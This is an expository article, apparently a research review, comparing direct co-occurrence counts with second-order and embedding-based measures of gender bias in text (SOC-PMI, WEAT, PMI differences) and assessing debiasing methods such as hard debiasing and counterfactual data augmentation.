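$$\mathrm{SOC}(w_1,w_2)=\frac{1}{\beta_1}\sum_{x\in X_1\cap X_2}\mathrm{PMI}(x,w_2)^{\gamma}+\frac{1}{\beta_2}\sum_{x\in X_1\cap X_2}\mathrm{PMI}(x,w_1)^{\gamma}$$

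Islam and Inkpen demonstrate it on 12 short sentences with 70 words in total. "Car" appears in six of them and "automobile" in the other six, so the two never meet and their PPMI is 0. "Car" has 23 neighbors with a positive PMI and "automobile" has 19, and they share two:

| Shared neighbor | Meetings with "car" | PMI with "car" | Meetings with "automobile" | PMI with "automobile" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
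| industry | 3 | 1.807 | 7 | 3.029 |
| recession | 1 | 2.544 | 1 | 2.544 |

The PMI values use base-2 logarithms. With γ = 3, the score is (3.029³ + 2.544³) / 23 + (1.807³ + 2.544³) / 19, or about 3.10.

The measure works well for its original purpose. On 100 million words of British English, it gave the correct answer to 61 of the 80 TOEFL synonym questions (76 percent), compared with 64 percent for LSA on its encyclopedia. A low SOC-PMI score for a gender test therefore does not simply reflect a poor measure of similarity.

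But the score depends heavily on where the lists end. PMI is biased toward rare words, which can push more common neighbors off the lists. *Improving a Fundamental Measure of Lexical Association* corrects this bias by giving less weight to co-occurrences with rare words. In the example, 21 of the 23 neighbors of "car" have the highest possible PMI, 3.544, because they appear in the text only near "car". "Industry" is last on the list, although it is one of the two words that connect "car" to "automobile".

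Islam and Inkpen set the length of a list with the formula

$$\beta=\frac{(\ln f)^2\,\log_2 n}{\delta}$$

where f is how often the word appears, n is the number of different words in the corpus and δ is a constant that the researcher chooses. They used δ = 0.7 for the 12 sentences, which allows up to 24 neighbors. With δ = 1, the limit would be 17. "Industry" and "recession" would drop off both lists, and the score would fall from 3.10 to 0.

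Apsel and Jones chose δ and γ by hand, using published human ratings of similarity and relatedness to find values that separated word pairs with similar meanings from pairs that are merely related. They do not report the values or show how other values would affect the results. Their choice may also have made the measure less sensitive to the links at issue here, since "brother" and "science" could at most be related.

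### Results for the three gender tests

Apsel and Jones checked each score with a permutation test. For science and arts, the test pools the 16 target words and redivides them into two groups of eight, which can be done in 12,870 ways. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a larger difference than the real one. It indicates whether the science words as a group differ from the arts words, but not whether the result would recur in another corpus.

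The gender tests gave these effect sizes, with the GloVe scores of Caliskan and colleagues for comparison:

| Test | GloVe | Direct | p | Second-order | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names: career or family | 1.81 | 1.67 | < .001 | 1.40 | .002 |
| Math and arts: male or female | 1.06 | 1.20 | .008 | 0.45 | .191 |
| Science and arts: male or female | 1.24 | 1.33 | .001 | 0.25 | .306 |

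All three associations are significant in direct counts, but only the one between gender and career is also significant in second-order counts. For science and arts, about three in ten other divisions of the target words gave a larger second-order difference than the actual division did.

The career result comes from women's names. In direct counts, men's names were associated equally strongly with career words and family words (p = .910), while women's names were associated less with career words and more with family words than men's names were. In second-order counts, women's names were as close to career words as men's names were (p = .821), so the whole effect came from women's names being closer to family words.

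The results for math and science are less clear-cut. Both men and women had a stronger direct association with arts words than with math words, and the positive score for math means only that this gap was larger for women. In the science test, science words had a significantly stronger direct association with men than with women (p = .020), but none of the second-order differences were significant.

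WEAT effect sizes do not measure how large an association is, so 1.33 and 0.25 cannot be read as shares, with direct links supplying five sixths of the association. Apsel and Jones also did not test whether the direct and second-order scores differ. With eight words in each target set, a nonsignificant 0.25 is compatible with either no association or a moderate one.

It is also unclear which gender words the tests included. Three of the eight words in each original list are pronouns: "he", "him" and "his" in one, and "she", "her" and "hers" in the other. The Snowball text-processing project includes all six in its English stop-word list, but Apsel and Jones used a different program, spaCy. If spaCy removed all six, five words would remain in each list, but the paper reports seven. Seven would make sense if the pronouns stayed in and spaCy merged "him" with "he" and "her" with "she", but the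 paper does not explain the number. Without pronouns, the scores would depend on words such as "brother" and "daughter", and a sentence that puts "he" near "astronomer" would add nothing to either score.

### An association that direct counts miss

Including the three gender tests, nine of the ten associations were significant in direct counts and five in second-order counts. Each was significant in at least one. These are the other seven:

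| Test | GloVe | Direct | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects: pleasant or unpleasant | 1.50 | 1.02 | 1.39 |
| Musical instruments and weapons: pleasant or unpleasant | 1.53 | 1.37 | 1.31 |
| White and Black names, longer name lists: pleasant or unpleasant | 1.41 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| White and Black names, shorter name lists: pleasant or unpleasant | 1.50 | 0.82 | 0.54 (not significant) |
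| The same shorter name lists, fewer pleasant and unpleasant words | 1.28 | 0.63 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Mental and physical illness: temporary or permanent | 1.38 | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.71 |
| Young and old people's names: pleasant or unpleasant | 1.21 | 0.88 | 0.56 (not significant) |

Apsel and Jones conclude that simple co-occurrence, mostly direct, can account for the biases. But the lead of direct over second-order associations depends partly on the significance threshold. They counted every p-value below .05 as significant, although running ten tests makes a chance result more likely. A strict correction would lower the threshold to .005, and six direct associations and all five second-order ones would still be significant.

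The second-order scores are also sensitive to the choice of words. Two of the tests used the same 18 White and 18 Black names but different words for "pleasant" and "unpleasant", 25 of each in one test and eight in the other. The direct score fell from 0.82 to 0.63, and the second-order score fell from 0.54 to −0.18. The gender tests used lists of only seven or eight words, so their low second-order scores might also change with other words.

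The illness test has the opposite pattern from the science test. Counting explicit pairs would show little association in this text, but the second-order score is close to its maximum of about 1.91, and GloVe also shows a strong association. In direct counts, the words for both mental and physical illness appeared more with permanent words, such as "chronic" and "constant", than with temporary ones, such as "brief" and "fleeting". In second-order counts, the words for physical illness were still closer to the permanent words, but the words for mental illness were closer to the temporary ones.

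Apsel and Jones suggest that people express this stereotype indirectly because it is less acceptable to call mental illness unstable outright. A simpler explanation is possible. The "mental illness" words are "sad", "hopeless", "gloomy", "tearful", "miserable" and "depressed", which mostly describe moods. Moods pass, so writers may describe them in similar language to other passing things without having any view of mental illness. Under either explanation, the test shows that a WEAT association can be strong in shared neighbors and weak in direct counts, although it has only six target words on each side and does not concern gender. The test does not settle whether this kind of similarity should count as bias.

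### Why single articles can still matter

The weak second-order score for science and arts is compatible with the New York Times study, in which some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words. A corpus-wide score is a net total, so indirect effects in opposite directions can largely cancel. If 100 articles each raise a score by 0.01 through indirect links and 90 articles each lower it by 0.01, the indirect links add only 0.10 overall, but deleting the 100 articles would lower the score by 1.

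SOC-PMI also uses fewer of a word's neighbors than GloVe, which uses all of them. With the settings Islam and Inkpen used for their British corpus, SOC-PMI keeps only the 386 neighbors with the highest PMI for a word that appears 100,000 times in a corpus with 500,000 different words. "He" appears near almost everything, so its PMI with "astronomer" is likely to be modest, and rarer words would probably fill the list. An article with "he" and "astronomer" can therefore affect GloVe without affecting SOC-PMI.

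Both scores leave out longer chains. In the earlier table with eight words, "he" and "science" would score 0 on both, although a two-dimensional embedding gave them identical vectors. The direct and second-order scores therefore do not add up to an embedding's score, and low values for both would not rule out an association in the embedding.

The direct and indirect parts also overlap, because SOC-PMI does not exclude words that appear together, and such words tend to share neighbors. The strong second-order score for gender and career could therefore come partly from the direct link between women's names and family words.

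A strong direct score does not mean that an embedding needs the direct links, as van Paridon and Lupyan's experiment with colors illustrates. Apsel and Jones show that direct counts are enough to detect most of the ten associations, but they removed no text, so they could not test whether the associations would remain without those counts.

The two studies also used different texts, web pages in one and a newspaper in the other, and different gender words in the science tests. Apsel and Jones kept the original lists, which contain "father", "uncle" and "grandfather". Brunet and colleagues have "male", "man" and "boy" instead, with corresponding changes to the female words.

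### Comparing the scores with embeddings

The GloVe scores come from an embedding trained on 840 billion tokens, 12,500 times as many as in Apsel and Jones's text. Apsel and Jones did not train an embedding on their own text, so differences between the scores could come from the text as easily as from the method. Across the ten tests, the GloVe scores correlate more closely with the second-order scores (r = 0.61) than with the direct ones (r = 0.36). This might mean that GloVe relies heavily on shared neighbors, but with only ten tests the difference between the correlations could easily be due to chance.

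In *Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations*, Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues compared direct counts and vectors from the same text, but only for gender and career. They tested how well each measure predicted the response times of about 800,000 people who took the Implicit Association Test online, and did not calculate WEAT scores. They used 12 combinations of three corpora, ranging from 100 million to 2 billion words, and four window sizes.

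For each combination, the researchers calculated the PPMI of two words directly and used three distance measures to compare the words' whole PPMI rows. They checked whether adding each measure clearly improved a prediction based on country, word frequency and word length, and repeated the check on the other half of the participants. None of the 12 direct PPMI measures passed in both halves, while 12 of the 36 row comparisons did. Both kinds of measure start from PPMI values, so comparing whole rows seems to have added useful information.

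The advantage was not large or consistent. Direct measures of all kinds had an average correlation of 0.18 with response times, compared with 0.22 for vectors of counts and 0.21 for word2vec. Some direct measures other than PPMI also passed in both halves, including 4 of the 12 based on the logarithm of how often two words appear together. A measure that predicts how quickly people respond to individual words may not be the better measure of gender bias in a text.

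## Measuring the gender of occupations by direct counts or by vector similarity

Researchers can check gender scores against employment records. If a score calculated from Wikipedia ranks occupations in roughly the same order as the share of women who work in them, it probably reflects something real. Two research groups used this check to compare direct co-occurrence with vector similarity. Both prefer direct co-occurrence, but for different reasons, and only one found that it fits the employment figures better.

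### The case against shared neighbors

Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2021) argue in *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence* that vector similarity can bring unrelated concepts into a gender score. In their example, "nurse" and "she" both appear near "woman" and "girl", which represent the female concept well. They also both appear near "midwife", which is gender-neutral by its dictionary definition, and "matron", which combines being female with being in charge of medical arrangements. All four shared neighbors raise the cosine similarity, so "nurse" looks more female partly because nurses and midwives do similar work.

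To find out which neighbors matter most, Rekabsaz and colleagues split the gender score of an occupation w into one contribution for each context word c:

$$\mathrm{contribution}(c)=\underset{z\in F}{\mathrm{mean}}\frac{e_{z:c}\,e_{w:c}}{\lVert e_z\rVert\,\lVert e_w\rVert}-\underset{z\in M}{\mathrm{mean}}\frac{e_{z:c}\,e_{w:c}}{\lVert e_z\rVert\,\lVert e_w\rVert}$$

F and M are lists of 28 female and 28 male words, and e_{w:c} is the strength of the direct co-occurrence between w and c. They applied this to the five gender-neutral occupations that scored as most female and the five that scored as most male. Four of the ten are:

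| Occupation | Context words with the largest contributions |
|---|---|
| nurse | midwife, nurse, matron, nursing, Filipina |
| manicurist | businesswoman, nurse, Filipina, seamstress, matron |
| captain | commanded, capt, quartermaster, enlisted, Hugh |
| engineer | Jagmal, surveyor, apprenticed, draughtsman, engineer |

None of the 56 words on the gender lists is in the top five for any of the ten occupations. "Captain" scores as male partly because "he" and "captain" both appear near "commanded" and "enlisted".

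Comparing words by their neighbors can associate an occupation with the wrong gender. Suppose every captain in a collection of texts is a woman, but the far more numerous majors, colonels and generals are men. "Captain" would then appear near "she". But "commanded", which also appears near "captain", would still appear near "he" more often than near "she", so the comparison could place "captain" on the male side.

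Some words in the table are relevant, though. "Hugh" is a man's name, so a text with "captain" near "Hugh" is probably about a male captain. A direct count that uses only pronouns, family words and similar terms would miss this evidence if none of them appeared nearby. It is also unclear how much the top five words matter, since there are almost 200,000 context words and the paper does not give the top five's share of the score.

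*Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, an earlier version of the paper, describes vector similarity as imprecise because of these unrelated words. In the published version, Rekabsaz and colleagues are more cautious, saying that whether the words are a problem depends on what the researcher wants to measure. They accept, for example, that indirect links through a word such as "cloth" may be useful for measuring the stereotype that links pink with girls. They add that existing vector measures would still include irrelevant words, and they leave open which measure is best for such cases.

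### Estimating direct co-occurrence from an embedding

Direct counts are sparse, because many related words never appear in the same window. Rekabsaz and colleagues therefore estimated direct co-occurrence from trained embeddings. Skip-gram learns to distinguish real neighbors from randomly drawn words, so it can estimate the probability that words w and c are real neighbors:

$$e_{w:c}=\sigma(v_w\cdot u_c),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

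Here v_w is the word vector of w and u_c is the context vector of c. For GloVe, they used the dot product itself and left out the constants that account for how common each word is. The gender score of an occupation is its average value with the female words minus its average value with the male words:

$$\psi(w)=\underset{c\in F}{\mathrm{mean}}\;e_{w:c}-\underset{c\in M}{\mathrm{mean}}\;e_{w:c}$$

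Suppose the lists contain only "she" and "he", and the vector for "nurse" has a dot product of 1.0 with the context vector of "she" and −0.5 with that of "he". The estimated probabilities are 0.73 and 0.38, so the score is 0.35 toward female.

The usual cosine similarity compares two word vectors and is high when the words appear near similar words. This score instead compares one word's word vector with the other's context vector to estimate whether the two words appear near each other.

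Rekabsaz and colleagues call their measure a smoothed first-order measure, but indirect links still affect it. In the earlier table with eight words, compression put a value of 0.5 in the cell for "he" and "chemist", although the two never appeared together. A low-dimensional skip-gram model can fill empty cells in a similar way, using what it learned from other words. Texts that contain neither "nurse" nor "she" can therefore change the estimate for the pair. Researchers who want a score unaffected by indirect links have to use the counts themselves.

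### Occupations on Wikipedia

Rekabsaz and colleagues trained their embeddings on the August 2017 English Wikipedia, with 300 dimensions and a window of five words. They compared the gender scores with the percentage of women in 40 occupations from the U.S. Department of Labor and in 96 occupations from 2015 census data. The table gives rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the occupations, and Pearson correlations, which also depend on how far apart their values are. "Cosine" is an occupation's average cosine similarity to the female words minus its average cosine similarity to the male words.

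| Method | Score | Labor, rank | Labor, Pearson | Census, rank | Census, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPMI | Cosine | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| PPMI | Direct | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| GloVe | Cosine | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| GloVe | Smoothed direct | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Skip-gram | Cosine | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Skip-gram | Smoothed direct | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

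The two PPMI rows give the clearest comparison because both scores come from the same table of PPMI values, with no embedding involved. The direct score uses only the 56 cells that pair the occupation with a gender word, while the cosine score uses whole rows of that table. The direct score fits the employment figures clearly better, so the other cells seem to add more noise than useful information here.

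The embeddings show much smaller differences. For GloVe, the cosine did better on the Labor data and almost as well on the census data. Rekabsaz and colleagues also say that direct PPMI scores beat every vector measure from GloVe and skip-gram on the census data. This holds for the rank correlation but not for the Pearson correlation, where skip-gram's cosine is slightly higher (0.65 against 0.64).

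These figures are uncertain because they come from so few occupations. A correlation of 0.57 from 40 occupations has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.31 to 0.75. The difference between two correlations is more certain than this interval suggests, because both use the same occupations, but Rekabsaz and colleagues do not report a test of that difference.

The employment data may also favor direct counts. A Wikipedia biography of a nurse puts "nurse" near "she" or "he", so direct counts partly record the gender of the people in the articles, which should follow employment to some extent. A stereotype could be stronger or weaker than the employment figures, so a score that captured the stereotype perfectly might correlate less with those figures than a score that only recorded who does the job.

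In another experiment, Rekabsaz and colleagues added copies of Wikipedia's sentences with the gender words swapped, first for half of the sentences and then for all of them. Both scores moved toward zero. The smoothed direct score changed by an average of 0.044 in the first step and 0.016 in the second, and the cosine changed by 0.037 and 0.012. Rekabsaz and colleagues conclude that the direct score is more sensitive to changes in a text. But the direct score also started further from zero for some occupations, such as "nurse" and "housekeeper", which it rated as more strongly female, so it had more room to fall.

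### A gender score with a confidence interval

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts*, calculate a gender score directly from co-occurrence counts. The score is the PMI of a word x with a list of female words A minus its PMI with a list of male words B. They treat each list as a single word, so P(x, A) is the probability that x appears near any of the female words.

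PMI compares how often two words meet with how often they would meet by chance, and it can also be written with a conditional probability:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,A)=\log\frac{P(x,A)}{P(x)P(A)}=\log\frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(x)}$$

P(x | A) is the share of all the words near female words that are x. When the two PMI values are subtracted, P(x) cancels:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,A)-\mathrm{PMI}(x,B)=\log\frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(x\mid B)}$$

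The score is the logarithm of how many times as likely x is to appear near female words as near male words. Four counts are enough to estimate it. In this invented example, x is "nurse":

| | "nurse" | Other words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near female words | 300 | 999,700 | 1,000,000 |
| Near male words | 240 | 2,999,760 | 3,000,000 |

"Nurse" makes up 0.03 percent of the words near female words and 0.008 percent of those near male words. The ratio is 3.75 and its logarithm is 1.32. The raw counts, 300 and 240, are closer together because the text contains three times as many words near male words as near female words.

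An odds ratio uses the "other words" column instead of the totals. If a and b are the two numbers in the female row, and c and d are those in the male row, then

$$\log\frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}\approx\log\frac{a/b}{c/d}$$

as long as a is much smaller than b and c is much smaller than d. In the example, the odds ratio is 3.751 instead of 3.750. Valentini and colleagues use this approximation because statisticians already have a standard error for the logarithm of an odds ratio:

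$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}+\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{d}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{c}}$$

The standard error of the log ratio here is √(1/300 + 1/240), or 0.087. The 95 percent confidence interval for the log ratio is 1.32 ± 1.96 × 0.087, or 1.15 to 1.49. "Nurse" is therefore between 3.2 and 4.4 times as likely to appear near female words as near male words. With counts of only 5 and 4 instead of 300 and 240, the ratio would still be 3.75, but its interval would run from 1.0 to 14.

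The logarithm is undefined if one of the two counts is zero, so Valentini and colleagues add a small value to all counts. This makes the interval more important for words with little data. Suppose a word never appears near any word from either list, so both of its cells contain only an added 0.5. With the totals above, its ratio would be about 3, which looks female only because the text has fewer words near female words than near male ones. The interval would run from about 0.06 to 150, so the score would rightly be treated as uninformative.

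The intervals are probably too narrow because the formula treats each co-occurrence as an independent event. One sentence about a nurse may contain both "she" and "her", and one biography may contain many such sentences. A few long articles could therefore make a score look more certain than it is.

Adding up the counts for each list also changes how much each word influences the score. WEAT gives "hers" the same weight as "she", which is one reason single articles containing "hers" could affect the New York Times score so much. The PMI difference weights each word in proportion to its frequency, so it depends mostly on pronouns. In the 2021 English Wikipedia counts that Valentini and colleagues published with their study of word frequency, pronouns account for 86 percent of the occurrences of the eight female words and 94 percent of those of the eight male words.

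### Similar correlations for PMI, GloVe and skip-gram

Valentini and colleagues compared the PMI difference with the usual difference in cosines on two corpora: 1.2 billion words from the English Wikipedia of 2014 and 2.4 billion words of film and television subtitles. They checked the scores against the share of women in 44 U.S. occupations and among people with each of 50 androgynous names. They also used more than 4,600 words that people had rated from very feminine to very masculine. These are the Pearson correlations:

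| Corpus | Compared with | PMI | GloVe | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Occupations | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Wikipedia | Names | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Wikipedia | Ratings | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Subtitles | Occupations | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Subtitles | Names | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Subtitles | Ratings | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

No method is consistently best, and the results change somewhat when words with uncertain scores have less weight. For the ratings on Wikipedia, for example, the weighted correlation falls to 0.44 for PMI but rises to 0.59 for GloVe and 0.66 for skip-gram. The ratings are the only one of the three comparisons that measures how people perceive words rather than who holds a job or has a name. So there is some evidence that vectors capture perceived gender better than direct counts do, but it depends on the weighting. The weights are not fully comparable,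 because *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* derives them from co-occurrence counts for PMI and from differences between gender words for the embeddings.

Rekabsaz and colleagues found a clearer advantage for direct scores than Valentini and colleagues did, but the two studies had different designs. Rekabsaz and colleagues averaged over the gender words instead of pooling the counts, and they used longer lists and a narrower window. Valentini and colleagues used a version of GloVe that adds each word's context vector to its word vector, so their GloVe scores were partly direct.

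The methods can disagree about individual words even when their correlations are similar. In the subtitles, "evil" is more likely to appear near male words than female words, so its PMI score is male, but an embedding gave it a female score. Valentini and colleagues consider such a result hard to explain because direct and indirect links both contribute to the cosine, and the score does not separate them.

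### What each kind of score can miss

Valentini and colleagues prefer PMI mainly because readers can understand it and test it. On Wikipedia, "nurse" has a score of 1.3172, which means it is 3.73 times as likely to appear near female words as near male words. A difference of 0.1 between two cosines can't be interpreted this way.

Significance tests for embeddings and for PMI also check different things. The usual embedding test redivides the 16 gender words into new lists and checks whether the score depends on the original division. The PMI test checks whether the score could be due to chance in the word counts. For androgynous names on Wikipedia, the embedding test found only one name with a significant skip-gram score, while the PMI test found significant scores for most names. Neither test can replace the other, since a result may hold for a large body of text but depend on the choice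 of gender words. When the lists contain only "she" and "he", however, only the PMI test can be used.

The argument for vectors is that they can use information from synonyms. Valentini and colleagues give the example of "nurture", whose PMI score on Wikipedia was statistically significant, and its rarer synonym "nourish", whose score was not. From the score for "nourish" alone, a researcher could not tell whether the text had no bias or too little data to detect one. A vector for "nourish" can draw on the contexts that the word shares with more common words.

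Valentini and colleagues recommend adding synonyms and other forms of a word to the word lists, which can turn an indirect link into a direct one. "He became an astronomer" does not affect the PMI score for "science", but it does affect the score for a list that includes "astronomer". Researchers can see which words count toward the score. But they have to think of the right words in advance, and a list with "astronomer" measures how people write about scientists as well as science.

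Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what a bias measure is for. Direct counts are better for finding out whether a newspaper writes about nurses mostly as women, where a link through "midwife" is irrelevant. Counting only the word "science" is too narrow for finding out whether the newspaper presents science as a male field, because an article about a male astronomer is relevant even if it never uses the word. For predicting how a program that uses the embedding will treat "nurse", the vectors themselves matter, wherever their similarity comes from. Valentini and colleagues limit their argument to bias in texts rather than models.

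### The effect of word frequency

Word frequency also distorts vector scores, independently of indirect links. When Valentini and colleagues shuffled Wikipedia texts, common words still scored as male. The effect was large for words that appeared more than about 10,000 times, and GloVe also gave rare words female scores on average. The PMI difference, calculated from the same shuffled texts, did not clearly depend on frequency, although it leaned slightly male at all frequencies.

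The likely reason is that embeddings encode word frequency, and "he" is more common than "she". In the unshuffled Wikipedia text, "he" appears 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* reports that common words have higher cosines with one another than with rare words, even in shuffled text. This happened with all 78 combinations of method and settings tested, so changing the window size or number of negative samples is unlikely to solve the problem.

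GloVe could give a rare job title such as "manicurist" a female score partly because the title is rare. Rekabsaz and colleagues do not report checking for this. The gap between a vector score and a direct score is therefore not a reliable measure of indirect links. The two scores differ even in shuffled text, where words have no meaningful links.

### Recent studies that measure gender with embeddings

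Most studies from 2025 and 2026 still use vectors, and their authors give largely practical reasons. In *Detecting gender bias in Arabic text through word embeddings*, Mourad, Abu Salem and Elbassuoni (2025) adapted WEAT and a measure called Direct Bias to Arabic newspapers and Wikipedia. Despite its name, Direct Bias uses vectors, not direct co-occurrence. They did this partly because the Arab world has little census data on women's and men's occupations. WEAT linked science to men and art to women in every dataset. Direct Bias consistently linked jobs such as nurse, maid and secretary to women, and in Moroccan news it also linked researcher, doctor and professor to them. The lack of census data makes text more valuable as evidence, but it also makes the results harder to check against employment figures.

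*Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) used the difference in cosines to follow gender stereotypes from 1900 to 1998, with a separate embedding for each year. Words for work and politics became less female before about 1945 and more female afterwards. For 18 occupations, the scores had a correlation of 0.364 with the share of women. Frequency is a particular concern for these trends because, if female words became more common over the century, the cosines could change even if the texts kept describing women's work in the same way.

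*Increasingly separate spheres*, a study of Chinese state discourse on gender from 1990 to 2023, combined the CBOW version of word2vec with fastText, which also learns from parts of words. It used this combination because many Chinese words consist of characters with meanings of their own. Learning from parts of words may help with rare words, but it does not stop word frequency from distorting gender scores. When *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* made "he" rare enough in Wikipedia, fastText gave every word a female score.

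Other studies place words on a gender axis. Following earlier work on culture and embeddings, *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) built an axis from five word pairs, such as "man" and "woman". It notes that the zero point of this axis does not depend on the average of any corpus. But a fixed zero point is not necessarily neutral, as the fastText result illustrates for an older kind of model. The study also standardized the scores from each of 12 language models across that model's vocabulary, then averaged them. Standardizing removes a general lean toward one gender, but not a lean that varies with word frequency.

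*Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2026) used older Twitter data to compare how well four embedding methods and three vector measures matched U.S. gender gaps. Word2vec with a gender axis matched best. The comparison did not include direct counts.

The thesis *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) applies a vector similarity measure (WEAT) to broad concepts such as family and a measure based on co-occurrence counts (PMI) to single descriptive words such as "honourable".

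## What remains after explicit gender pairs are balanced or removed

Debiasing, the attempt to remove gender bias from an embedding, can test how much explicit links matter. If "nurse" leaned female only because of its links to words such as "she", cutting or balancing those links should remove the lean. Researchers have tried this on finished vectors and on the training text.

### Direct and indirect bias

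In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) distinguished two kinds of bias in word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Direct bias is an association between a gender-neutral word and a gendered pair, as when "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he". Indirect bias is an association between two gender-neutral words that arises from gender. For example, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", perhaps because "receptionist" and "softball" are both associated with women.

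This differs from an indirect co-occurrence, in which a neutral word connects a gendered word to another neutral word, as "astronomer" connects "he" to "science". Here, the gendered word "she" connects two neutral words, "receptionist" and "softball". Deleting every gendered word from the finished embedding would not change how close "receptionist" is to "softball".

To measure indirect bias, Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten pairs, such as "she" and "he", into a single gender direction. They then calculated how much of the similarity between two words disappears without it:

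$$\beta(w,v)=\frac{w\cdot v-\dfrac{w_\perp\cdot v_\perp}{\lVert w_\perp\rVert\,\lVert v_\perp\rVert}}{w\cdot v}$$

Here w and v are word vectors of length 1, and w_⊥ and v_⊥ are the same vectors with the part along the gender direction subtracted. Suppose two words have a cosine of 0.20 and each has a gender component of 0.3. Removing that component lowers their cosine to (0.20 − 0.09) / 0.91, or 0.12, so β, the share of the original cosine that is lost, is about 40 percent. For "softball", β was 67 percent with "receptionist", 35 percent with "waitress" and −1 percent with "pitcher".

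"Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?" mainly proposes hard debiasing, which subtracts the gender component from every neutral word and makes neutral words equally similar to both members of pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". Human judges rated 19 percent of the top 150 "she–he" analogies as stereotyped before debiasing and 6 percent after. "Receptionist" also dropped out of the five occupations closest to "softball" on a scale from "softball" to "football", but "bookkeeper" stayed.

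Bolukbasi and colleagues also warn against relying on explicit counts. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because writers tend to leave out what readers already assume. Counting such phrases would make "nurse" look male.

### Clusters that survive the removal of the gender direction

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) checked whether gender could still be recovered from debiased vectors. They tested hard debiasing and GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe that concentrates gender in the last number of each vector so users can drop that number.

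The first test used the 500 words that had leaned most female and the 500 most male before debiasing, excluding words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother". A program given no gender labels divided these words into two clusters. In a second test, a classifier was trained on 1,000 strongly leaning words and predicted the original lean of 4,000 others. Random guessing would be 50 percent accurate in both tests.

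| Method | Clusters before | Clusters after | Classifier before | Classifier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| GN-GloVe | 100% | 85.6% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The share of male-leaning words among a word's nearest neighbors correlated with the word's own lean in the original word2vec vectors at 0.74 before hard debiasing and 0.69 after it.

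Gonen and Goldberg also ran the WEAT for science and arts with men's and women's first names in place of words such as "he" and "girl", which both methods target. The names still differed significantly in their association with science and arts after hard debiasing (p = 0.047) and in GN-GloVe (p = 0.006).

These results are less surprising because the gender direction contributes little to most similarities. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' vectors, 327 occupation words had an average absolute cosine of 0.08 with the gender direction. For two words with that value, the direction contributes only 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064, to their cosine. Removing it hardly changes the other 299 dimensions.

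Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under idealized conditions, subtracting the gender component is equivalent to training on a corpus in which every neutral word has the same co-occurrence statistic with both words of each chosen pair. Balancing "man" and "woman" does not guarantee balance for "policeman" and "policewoman", and they suggest this may explain the clusters. A corpus can therefore be balanced for a short list of pairs and still contain a good deal of other gender information.

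But the clusters do not show which documents produced them. "Nurse" and "receptionist" may be close because of direct or indirect links, and Gonen and Goldberg could not separate the two kinds of link because they removed no text.

### Gender or ordinary meaning

The clusters may also have little to do with gender. The most female-leaning words in Gonen and Goldberg's word2vec list include "petite", "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-leaning include "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman". A program that separated sports from clothing and the body would classify many of these words correctly without using gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues raise the same problem with "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean strongly male but are also similar because both concern mathematics. A fairer test would compare words on the same topic, such as medical jobs that lean in opposite directions.

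Gonen and Goldberg's concern applies regardless of where the similarity came from. A résumé-screening program could learn from biased past decisions to favor some male-leaning words, then extend that preference to others, even if it never saw a candidate's gender. So even a legitimate similarity can have an unfair effect. Whether it does depends on the program and its training data, which the cluster tests do not measure.

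Removing more gender information can also weaken valid associations. *OSCaR* (2020) points out that subtracting a gender direction can weaken the link between "pregnant" and "female", for example, and still leave bias behind. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) found that disabling the neurons most responsible for stereotyped predictions in two language models also made the models much worse at factual ones, such as using "she" for a woman.

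### Swapping gendered words in the text

Lu and colleagues proposed counterfactual data augmentation in 2018. Before training, this method adds a copy of the corpus with gendered words swapped, as Rekabsaz and colleagues did with Wikipedia, so that "the woman cleaned the kitchen" also appears as "the man cleaned the kitchen". The basic version uses 124 word pairs.

An invented example shows how balancing "he" and "she" affects indirect links. The original sentence is "Tom said he was a handsome engineer," and the copy changes only "he" to "she". In this example, other texts put "engineer" near "science".

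| Link in the original | Link in the copy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| he – engineer | she – engineer | balanced |
| he – engineer – science | she – engineer – science | balanced |
| Tom – engineer | Tom – engineer | no equivalent for a woman's name |
| handsome – engineer | handsome – engineer | unchanged |

Swapping "Tom" for a woman's name as well would balance the third link. The last link would remain, although writers may put "handsome" near "engineer" partly because they usually have a man in mind.

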